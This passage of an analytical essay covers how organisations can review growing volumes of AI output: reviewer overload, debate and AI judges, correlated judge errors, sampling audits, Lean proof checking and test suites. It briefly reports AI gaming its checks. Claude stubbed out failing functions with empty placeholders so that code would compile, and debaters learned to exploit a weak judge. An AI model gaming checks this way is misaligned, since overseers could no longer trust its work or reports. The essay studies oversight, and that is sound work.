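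The preprint server arXiv has already imposed limits. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, citing a surge it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026 it restricted each person to two submissions a month. Mathematics submissions from January to August 2026 were still 33.5% higher than in the same months of 2025, and a limit per person can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

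Some journal and conference reviewers may be saving time by having AI write their reviews, which would defeat the purpose of peer review. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, were entirely AI-generated. Overload is one possible reason, but reviewers with light loads might also do this for convenience.

Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting, but one month is weak evidence of lasting growth. Patent offices have long used fees to discourage large applications. After the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, so the fees may have reduced the number of claims more than the work of examining them.

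These figures show rising volume and some attempts to limit it. None of them measures whether reviewers now catch a smaller share of errors, the part of Naito's argument that matters most for a verifiability threshold.

### Who will train the next reviewers?

Review capacity can also shrink. People usually learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it for years. Catalini and colleagues warn that automating those junior tasks removes the training that produces senior reviewers, a problem they call the missing junior loop. They add that experts may speed up the loss by recording what they know, because firms can use the records to train systems that replace the experts.

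Employment is an early but indirect sign. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray mentions research in which employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by around 16%. Other changes in the economy could account for some of that drop, and hiring fewer junior employees today would not reduce the number of senior reviewers for several years.

The loss of reviewers may be small compared with the growth in review load. Suppose an organisation has 100 senior reviewers, five retire every year, and five juniors normally replace them. If 16% fewer juniors are promoted, about 92 reviewers remain after ten years. With load growing 30% a year, that loss brings overload forward by only about four months.

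A loss of skill could do more damage. The Polish endoscopists described earlier found growths about 21% less often in unaided examinations after their clinics introduced AI. If a reviewer who catches 80% of errors declined by the same proportion, they would catch 63%, and the share they miss would rise from 20% to 37%. But that study measured doctors doing the task themselves, and people who review AI output every day might lose less skill, or different skills.

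Review is also becoming a poorer way to learn. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers agreed that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% disagreed. One reason is that some authors pass a reviewer's comments to an AI agent. Half the developers also found review less useful for learning new ways to write code. Its value for understanding the codebase did not clearly change, which suggests that the loss is partial. These findings don't measure how well the developers review code.

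Catalini and colleagues suggest that simulated practice with AI could replace some of the lost experience and speed up training. An organisation that already plants errors to test reviewers could start by showing trainees the ones they missed. It could also reserve some ordinary cases for junior staff to do without AI, which takes more time now but maintains a supply of people who know how to do the work.

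### Four ways to respond

When an AI system produces more than an organisation can review, the organisation can limit the volume, review each output less thoroughly, check only a sample, or stop using the system for some tasks. Suppose a team can properly review 1,000 outputs a week and catches 80% of the faulty ones it reads. The system now produces 2,000 outputs a week, of which 100 are faulty. Of the 500 outputs for complex cases, 70 are faulty, and of the 1,500 for routine cases, 30 are faulty.

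| Response | AI outputs used | Errors that escape | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the volume to 1,000, with the same mix of cases | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Read all 2,000 in half the usual time, if detection falls to 50% | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| Read a random 1,000 and release the rest unread | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% |
| Stop using AI for complex cases, and read a random 1,000 of the rest | 1,500 | 14 | 0.9% |

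If the organisation tolerates an escape rate of 1%, only the first and last responses pass.

Limiting volume keeps reviewers working under the conditions in which the organisation tested them, so their measured detection rate still applies. This is easy for a company that runs its own agents but hard for a court, which can't turn people away after their first two cases. It also gives up half of the system's output. Competition makes firms reluctant to accept that loss, so they may need pressure from a regulator or an insurer.

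Reviewing less deeply is probably the most common response, because it requires no decision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the shift happened through thousands of quick approvals. But in the example, reading everything in half the time catches more errors than reading half of it properly, provided that the detection rate stays above 40%. The organisation won't know whether the rate stays that high unless it tests its reviewers again at the new speed.

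In this example, sampling leaves more errors uncorrected, but it lets reviewers estimate how many there are, and they may need only a few hundred outputs to do so. Sampling suits work where the outputs are safe enough to release unread. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, set targets for review depth as well as the amount of output, and track the code that nobody reads.

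Withdrawing the system from complex cases works well here because those cases contain most of the errors and the organisation can identify them beforehand. If it can't, or if errors are spread evenly, withdrawal helps much less. The table leaves out the mistakes people make when they do the withdrawn work by hand. If the 500 complex cases go back to the same specialists who review the routine ones, the team will no longer have time to read 1,000 outputs a week, and the organisation will have to withdraw the system from fewer cases or find more staff.

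## Can AI systems do some of the reviewing?

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers now look at most code changes, while people review a smaller share than they used to. An organisation that is short of reviewers can use AI for review in three ways:

- AI points out possible faults, and a person decides what to do about each output.
- AI grades every output, and people audit a sample of the grades.
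- AI approves outputs alone.

If a person makes every decision, the organisation still has to measure that person's detection rate when assisted by the AI. If AI approves outputs alone, the error condition uses the AI's detection rate instead of the reviewers', and someone has to measure it.

### How a weaker judge could assess stronger work

Confirming a fault is usually easier than finding one. A lawyer checking a 40-page contract has to search all of it, but if a model reports that clause 12 contradicts a definition in clause 3, the lawyer can check this by reading those two clauses. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in software at OpenAI, where writing a correct change often takes a broad search but showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks.

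A reviewer can investigate a false criticism and dismiss it, but has no way to notice a criticism that the model left out. Debate addresses this by adding an opponent. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers while a judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. If one debater makes a false claim, the other has a chance to expose it, so the judge should only need to settle the point in dispute.

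The debate scheme assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that a judge may be unable to distinguish the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's reasoning, and that a debate may become too long for a person to follow.

Early results were mixed. In June 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Trębacz and colleagues say it shaped their later methods, but it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the debate studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues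 found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts that the judge lacked.

### Do people judge better with this help?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. GPT-3.5 answered three of each person's questions correctly and one incorrectly, and participants knew only that the model was usually right. They chose an answer, questioned the model freely, and then chose again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, in effect a one-round debate.

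People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time with the model's help, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model alone had been wrong, or about 38%. The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so people lost about 100 right answers while correcting 72 wrong ones. The 38% also overstates how often people caught the model's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

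Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. These participants moved less towards the model's answer in general, so they may have become more sceptical without becoming much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues report a clearer benefit from debate. They recruited 507 participants for five experiments on scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most non-specialists, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate experiment, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold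 a mistaken belief about the topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Specialists would presumably do better than these volunteers. The study measured overall accuracy and didn't separate missed faults from false alarms, so it doesn't give a detection rate for a verifiability threshold.

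Debate was less reliable when the judge was a language model. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in which four kinds of oversight, including debate, each succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### Finding bugs with a person and a machine

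Software provides better evidence on detection because developers eventually discover many of the bugs that reviewers missed. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past code changes, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half later, so the human detection rate is 50% by design.

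The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. People had caught half the bugs, so a person and the AI together would have found 82.1%. That figure would have been about 86% if the AI's misses were unrelated to people's, so the AI is somewhat more likely to miss the bugs that people miss.

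The 82.1% is a sum of separate results, and nobody in the study reviewed code with the AI's findings in front of them. It assumes that people would recognise every correct finding and keep searching as carefully as before. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which this assumption failed. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews shifted their attention, found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviewers also did up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find.

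False alarms are harder to count in this kind of test. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measured false alarms directly. Six AI reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain it and propose a fix. Asking for explanations should help the person making the decision, but it can also give them more false alarms to deal with.

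Explanations can also save time. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), reviewers decided whether warnings from an older kind of bug-finding software were real. Explanations from a language model cut their average time per warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. For an organisation that fails the capacity condition, a saving like that could matter more than a higher detection rate, provided that reviewers don't accept the explanations without checking them.

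### AI code review in daily use at OpenAI

OpenAI's automated reviewer examines every code change that the company's engineers propose, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Trębacz and colleagues chose to have it miss some bugs in exchange for higher precision, the share of its comments that are right, because they expected engineers to ignore a noisy tool. They want comments whose expected benefit exceeds their cost:

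P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes 10 more. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If a correct comment would save ten hours instead, a 2.5% chance is enough. A reviewer tuned for engineers' convenience may therefore not report uncertain but serious faults that a hospital or a bank would want to know about.

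Letting the model see the whole codebase and run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The share of comments acted on is only a rough measure of precision, since engineers can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

These figures also don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI tested it on bugs that people had already confirmed, so the test excluded any that everyone had overlooked. The company reports that fewer changes now need a later bug fix, but warns that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

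The reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes much of the code. Engineers acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by AI, compared with 53% on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both. The gap could have several causes, including that the model is somewhat worse at judging its own kind of work.

### Letting an AI grade everything

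An LLM judge can grade outputs that no person will ever read. To validate one, researchers have experts grade a sample of the same outputs and compare the two sets of grades. When faults are rare, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts nearly all the time, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

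The judge that approves everything scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), ten physicians and nine language models marked answers to 3,800 medical questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 against the consensus of the others, so the model was nearly as good a marker as one more physician. But the physicians declined to judge more often as questions became harder, while seven of the nine models almost never declined. An organisation that uses a model as a judge therefore can't assume it will pass difficult cases to a person.

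Kappa also counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equal disagreements, so a judge with a good kappa could still miss too many faults.

Researchers have found several faults in LLM judges that are easy to test for:

- **Order.** A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of where it appears. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two benchmarks that document this. An organisation can run each comparison twice with the order reversed, and send the case to a person if the verdict changes.
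- **Length.** Judges tend to prefer longer answers whatever their quality. Padding a few answers with empty sentences will show whether their grades rise.
- **Own work.** Four of the five models that marked their own answers in Philipp and colleagues' study were more generous to them than models from other families were.

A judge that favours its own work can choose the worse of two outputs. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A manager who let such a model choose between its own work and a good employee's could therefore reject the better one.

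Few people who use LLM judges in medicine test for these faults. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. Thirty-six reported no bias testing. Three tested for the effect of order, two for favouring the judge's own output and one for the effect of length. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the others was three. Only one of the systems was in routine use, so there is still time to test such judges before they affect many patients.

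Li and colleagues also found that AI judges' agreement with experts depended heavily on the task. It was 0.82–0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning, though the studies used different measures. Physicians often agree with each other no better on complex cases, so there is no firm standard for evaluating AI judges in those cases.

### When two checkers miss the same faults

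As with human reviewers, a second checker helps most when it misses different faults from the first. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they fail on exactly the same items, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, for two checkers that each miss a share m of faults,

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

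where φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Out of 1,000 outputs with 50 faults:

| Correlation (φ) | Faults both checkers miss | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.39 | 10% | 5 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 |

An organisation that needs to catch 95% of faults would pass if the misses were unrelated and fail in both other cases.

The middle row uses a correlation from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

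effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 judges, the result is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent opinions would justify. The panel did no better than its best member.

People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are really minority opinions. But other evidence suggests that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies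 had built them. Buying a checker from another supplier probably helps less than it seems to, and the benefit could shrink as models improve.

An AI judge that shares errors with the system it grades will score that system too high, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It will also mark a right answer as wrong if it would have answered incorrectly itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Having a system check its own answers carries the greatest risk of shared errors, and it did little to reduce review in Ahuja's tests.

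More sophisticated ways of combining judges' votes help only a little. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gave less weight to judges that tend to err together, and this beat a simple majority. But Kohli found that established methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the methods were given the right answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring how much the checker's errors overlap with the system's. An organisation can do this by giving both the same planted errors and counting those that neither catches.

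### Can AI approve work alone?

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer could decide alone which code changes to accept. The researchers collected 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a further check by the researchers showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, and could run code and write their own tests.

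The best reviewer was the largest model, Opus, at high effort, which caught 55% of the wrong changes. At low effort, Opus caught only 33%. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers caught 205 of 495 wrong changes (41%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). Opus's reviews cost about nine cents each on average, so price is hardly an obstacle.

Shen and colleagues estimate that about 16.7% of such changes are wrong even though they pass the usual tests. Out of 1,000 changes, Opus at high effort would therefore let through about 75 wrong ones, or 7.5%. To bring that down to 1%, it would have to catch 94% of all the wrong changes.

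The true performance may be better than this, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. However, two of the three researchers work for a company whose product reviews code in this way, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad. Performance also depends heavily on how difficult the faults are to detect. The AI reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* accepted only about 1% of faulty programs.

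AI approval could still meet the error condition when the system makes few errors or its errors do little harm. The capacity condition becomes easy to meet because people spend time only on audits. It is unclear, though, whether the organisation can know d.

### Who checks the checker?

One objection is that an AI checker can't certify anything until someone has checked it. *Pramana* (2026) describes this as a regress. Measuring an LLM judge's accuracy requires the right answers, and software tests supply only some of them because tests miss bugs. Getting better answers takes a stronger judge, whose accuracy must then be measured too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that AI evaluating AI has no external ground truth, so the evaluation can repeat errors the models learned in training.

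If people measure how reliably an AI judge catches faulty outputs, they don't need another AI to check the judge. They can take a random sample of outputs, including ones the judge approved, identify the faulty ones, and count how many of those it flagged. This doesn't require them to understand how the judge works or reread everything it grades. Suppose they audit 1,000 outputs and find 50 faulty ones, of which the judge flagged 40. Its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If 5% of all outputs are faulty, the judge will miss faults in about 1% of all outputs. After people have read those 1,000 outputs, the judge can grade 100,000 similar ones.

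An organisation can measure an AI reviewer as it would a human one, by having auditors check a sample of its work. The reviewer's work can be useful without certification by a better reviewer, just as a radiologist's can. The auditors will make some mistakes, but the organisation can estimate how many and correct for them, as in other sampling audits.

The measured detection rate can also stop being valid. If developers train the system to score well with the judge, it may learn to produce the faults that the judge misses, and the old rate will then be too high. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which AI debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. People should therefore audit new outputs after any such training, and developers should ideally keep at least one judge out of it.

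The reply to the regress fails when people can't tell which of the audited outputs are faulty. Suppose that 20 of the 50 faulty outputs contain a kind of fault that neither the auditors nor the judge can recognise. The auditors find the other 30, and the judge flagged 27 of those:

| | What the audit reports | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs per 1,000 | 30 | 50 |
| Judge's detection rate | 90% | 54% |
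| Escaped errors per 1,000 | 3 | 23 |

A larger sample would not help. Auditors could use critiques or a debate to help them label the hard cases, but the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments were still wrong at least a third of the time after a debate. A model that misses the same faults as the judge would not help auditors find these 20.

Later events sometimes supply the missing labels. A tumour that everyone overlooked appears on the next scan, or a program that everyone approved crashes. An organisation that records such cases can check how its judge rated them. But the evidence may take years to arrive, and some faults are never discovered, such as when neither the AI nor the doctor considered a better treatment.

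## Which outputs can be checked without a specialist reading them?

A machine check, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests, can test some outputs without a reader's judgement. Its detection rate doesn't fall when volume grows or errors become rare, as a reviewer's can through fatigue or boredom. But it detects only the faults it was designed to find.

### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

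Suppose someone asks an AI system for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 1,022,117. A person trying each prime number in turn would need 169 divisions to find the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, but only one multiplication to check it. The check works whether the system reasoned well or guessed. Computer scientists use the term "certificate" for information that makes an answer quick to confirm.

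Multiplying the proposed factors together confirms only their product. If the task was to find the prime factors of 63, the answer 9 × 7 would pass even though 9 isn't prime, so the check would also have to test whether each factor is prime. For other tasks, a quick check covers only part of what people want to know. Anyone can add up the length of a delivery route, but the total doesn't show whether a shorter route exists.

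A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem, written in a language such as Lean in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describe the central idea as a small trusted program, called a kernel, that checks proofs nobody has to trust.

Until recently, writing such proofs took too long for most purposes. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that each page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours, and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, a 166-page proof from OpenAI would have taken 132,800 hours of human work, but OpenAI took 17 hours.

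### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which the function equals 0. These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Some are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others are complex numbers whose real part is ½.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Reading it at one line a second for 40 hours a week would take over two years. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge also tried to produce a version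 in ordinary mathematical prose, but called the result, which passed 250,000 pages, unreadable.

Checking a major proof usually takes months, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. This one took a day. The people who develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that:

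1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

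Computers did nearly all the checking for the last three. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log in which one checker processes about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

A proof checker establishes that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few assumptions called axioms. People still have to know what the axioms are, because anyone can "prove" a conjecture by assuming it. Sutherland had Lean list the axioms behind the proof, and they were the three standard ones. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports the same result and a scan of every file for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

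The checkers can also have bugs. AI agents have become very good at finding them, and in August Lean's creator had to publish two reports on flaws in its kernel. Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker's bugs unless someone asked it to. Even so, the Lean manual classes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and recommends the strictest checks for them.

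### What people still had to read

No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines that a person has to read to know what the release proves, which covers the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems. In words, the line for the hypothesis itself is:

Take any complex number s for which zeta(s) = 0. Unless s is 1 or a negative even number, its real part is ½.

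Even a small omission can matter: without the clause about even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta(−2) = 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. The first formal version of the hypothesis lacked the clause about 1, and two other mathematicians noticed the gap. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) note in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that this version would have been trivially false if the assigned value had been 0. The value is about −0.98, so the missing clause made no difference.

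A theorem statement that is too weak is a more dangerous mistake than a false one, because it can still have a valid proof, while nobody can prove a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, looks at 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but people who heard only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

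The statement can also be long. The one for the Riemann hypothesis is short because mathematicians had already defined the zeta function in Mathlib and reviewed the definition. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a large theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

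Mathematicians also want more from a proof than validity. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide to this one with the help of AI. The guide is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A much shorter Lean version, about 76,000 lines long, appeared within a week and passed the same kinds of check, but people are still working out why the argument works.

### What a test suite shows

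Software rarely comes with a proof. Developers instead write tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A passing test shows only that the program works for those inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how much a good test suite can check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The change added about a million lines. Sumner read much of the code and had other copies of Claude review all of it, but relied heavily on the test suite, which on Linux has over 60,000 tests and makes nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner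 merged the new version after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on all six platforms.

The new version had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction to update a list of files sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such an instruction in every version of the program, but Rust omits it from the version users receive, so a feature that reloads web pages during development broke for some users. In another, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some projects.

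Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a good result, although it counts only the ones people have found, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the same test suite had evidently not prevented.

The port was also unusually easy to test. Its goal was to make the new program behave like the old one, and the tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both. A team building something new has no earlier version to compare it with.

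A proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the programming language Lean, passed its tests, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Amazon combines proof and testing for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove security properties of a simplified model of Cedar, then test whether the real code behaves like the model (de Moura, 2026).

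### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers would refuse

Code can pass every test and still not be wanted. Four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed nearly 300 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks that uses tests to grade solutions. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how strict the maintainers were. (The adjustment was needed because they would have accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the same projects had already adopted.)

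Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes code harder to maintain. The tests rarely failed good changes. For 27 tasks, the maintainers also looked at changes that had failed the tests, and they found a good change for only one of those tasks.

The newest model in that comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments. Current agents would probably do better, especially on style. But a team that releases whatever passes its tests still relies on those tests to cover everything its maintainers care about.

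### When the answer key is wrong

A machine check often compares an output with a reference answer, which can be wrong. In TheoPhysEval, an October 2026 test of AI on research calculations in theoretical physics, several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were flawed. According to OpenAI, a common cause of flaws in such benchmarks is that developers often write tests to confirm their own solution, so the tests can reject a different one that works equally well.

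Mistakes in the answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and a system gets 20 questions wrong. If the system's wrong answers never match the key's, the check will mark all 20 wrong, plus about 49 right answers. The system's error rate is 2% but appears to be 6.9%. A system with a quarter as many errors would appear to have an error rate of 5.5%, so a three-quarters drop in errors would look like a drop of about a fifth.

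A person can fix much of this by looking at the 69 failures instead of all 1,000 answers. They will still miss questions where the system's answer and the answer key have the same mistake, because those answers pass.

### From reading outputs to reading specifications

In all these cases, people review a specification, which is whatever the machine checks the output against: a formal statement, a set of tests or an answer key. If S is the time it takes to write and review the specification, and u is the share of outputs that the machine check can't settle, then

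review load = S + u × V × L

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a week and each takes 6 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours a week. If a machine check settles 98% of them, people need 200 hours a week to review the rest. They also need time to write the specification for the check and to revise it whenever the task changes.

The specification deserves far more care than any single output, because a gap in it can let the same error through every time. AI systems tend to find these gaps. When the goal at one stage of the Bun port was to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Similarly, a compression program could meet the requirement that unpacking a file gives back the original without making any file smaller.

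Nobody seems to have measured how completely specifications capture what people want in different kinds of work. The following order, from most to least complete, is therefore a judgement:

| Kind of work | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Every step of a proof | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Code | Behaviour on tested inputs, and sometimes on all inputs | Untested behaviour, ease of maintenance, whether the feature is the right one |
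| Data extraction | Formats, totals, whether a quoted passage is in the source | Whether the passage means what the record says, and what is missing |
| Medical advice | Dose limits, recorded allergies, known drug interactions | Whether the diagnosis and treatment suit this patient |
| Policy analysis | Arithmetic, whether cited sources exist | Assumptions, forecasts, and how to weigh one group's interests against another's |

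Whether document work or software work is easier to specify can depend on the task. Copying the total from a standard invoice is easier to specify than designing a new app, but deciding which contract clauses count as unusual is harder to specify than porting a program that already has good tests.

AI also tends to be better at the work near the top of the table, partly because developers can use machine checks to train it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently added tasks to its tests that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So reviewers are likely to find more errors in the work that most needs human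 review.

### Where a threshold can be met at very large volume

Suppose a system extracts a million records a month, 1% of them are wrong, and the organisation tolerates up to 1,000 undetected wrong records a month (0.1% of the total). If machine checks catch 95% of the 10,000 wrong records, 500 go undetected, which is within the limit. People only have to deal with the records that fail the checks and audit a random sample of those that pass, to find out whether the checks do catch 95%.

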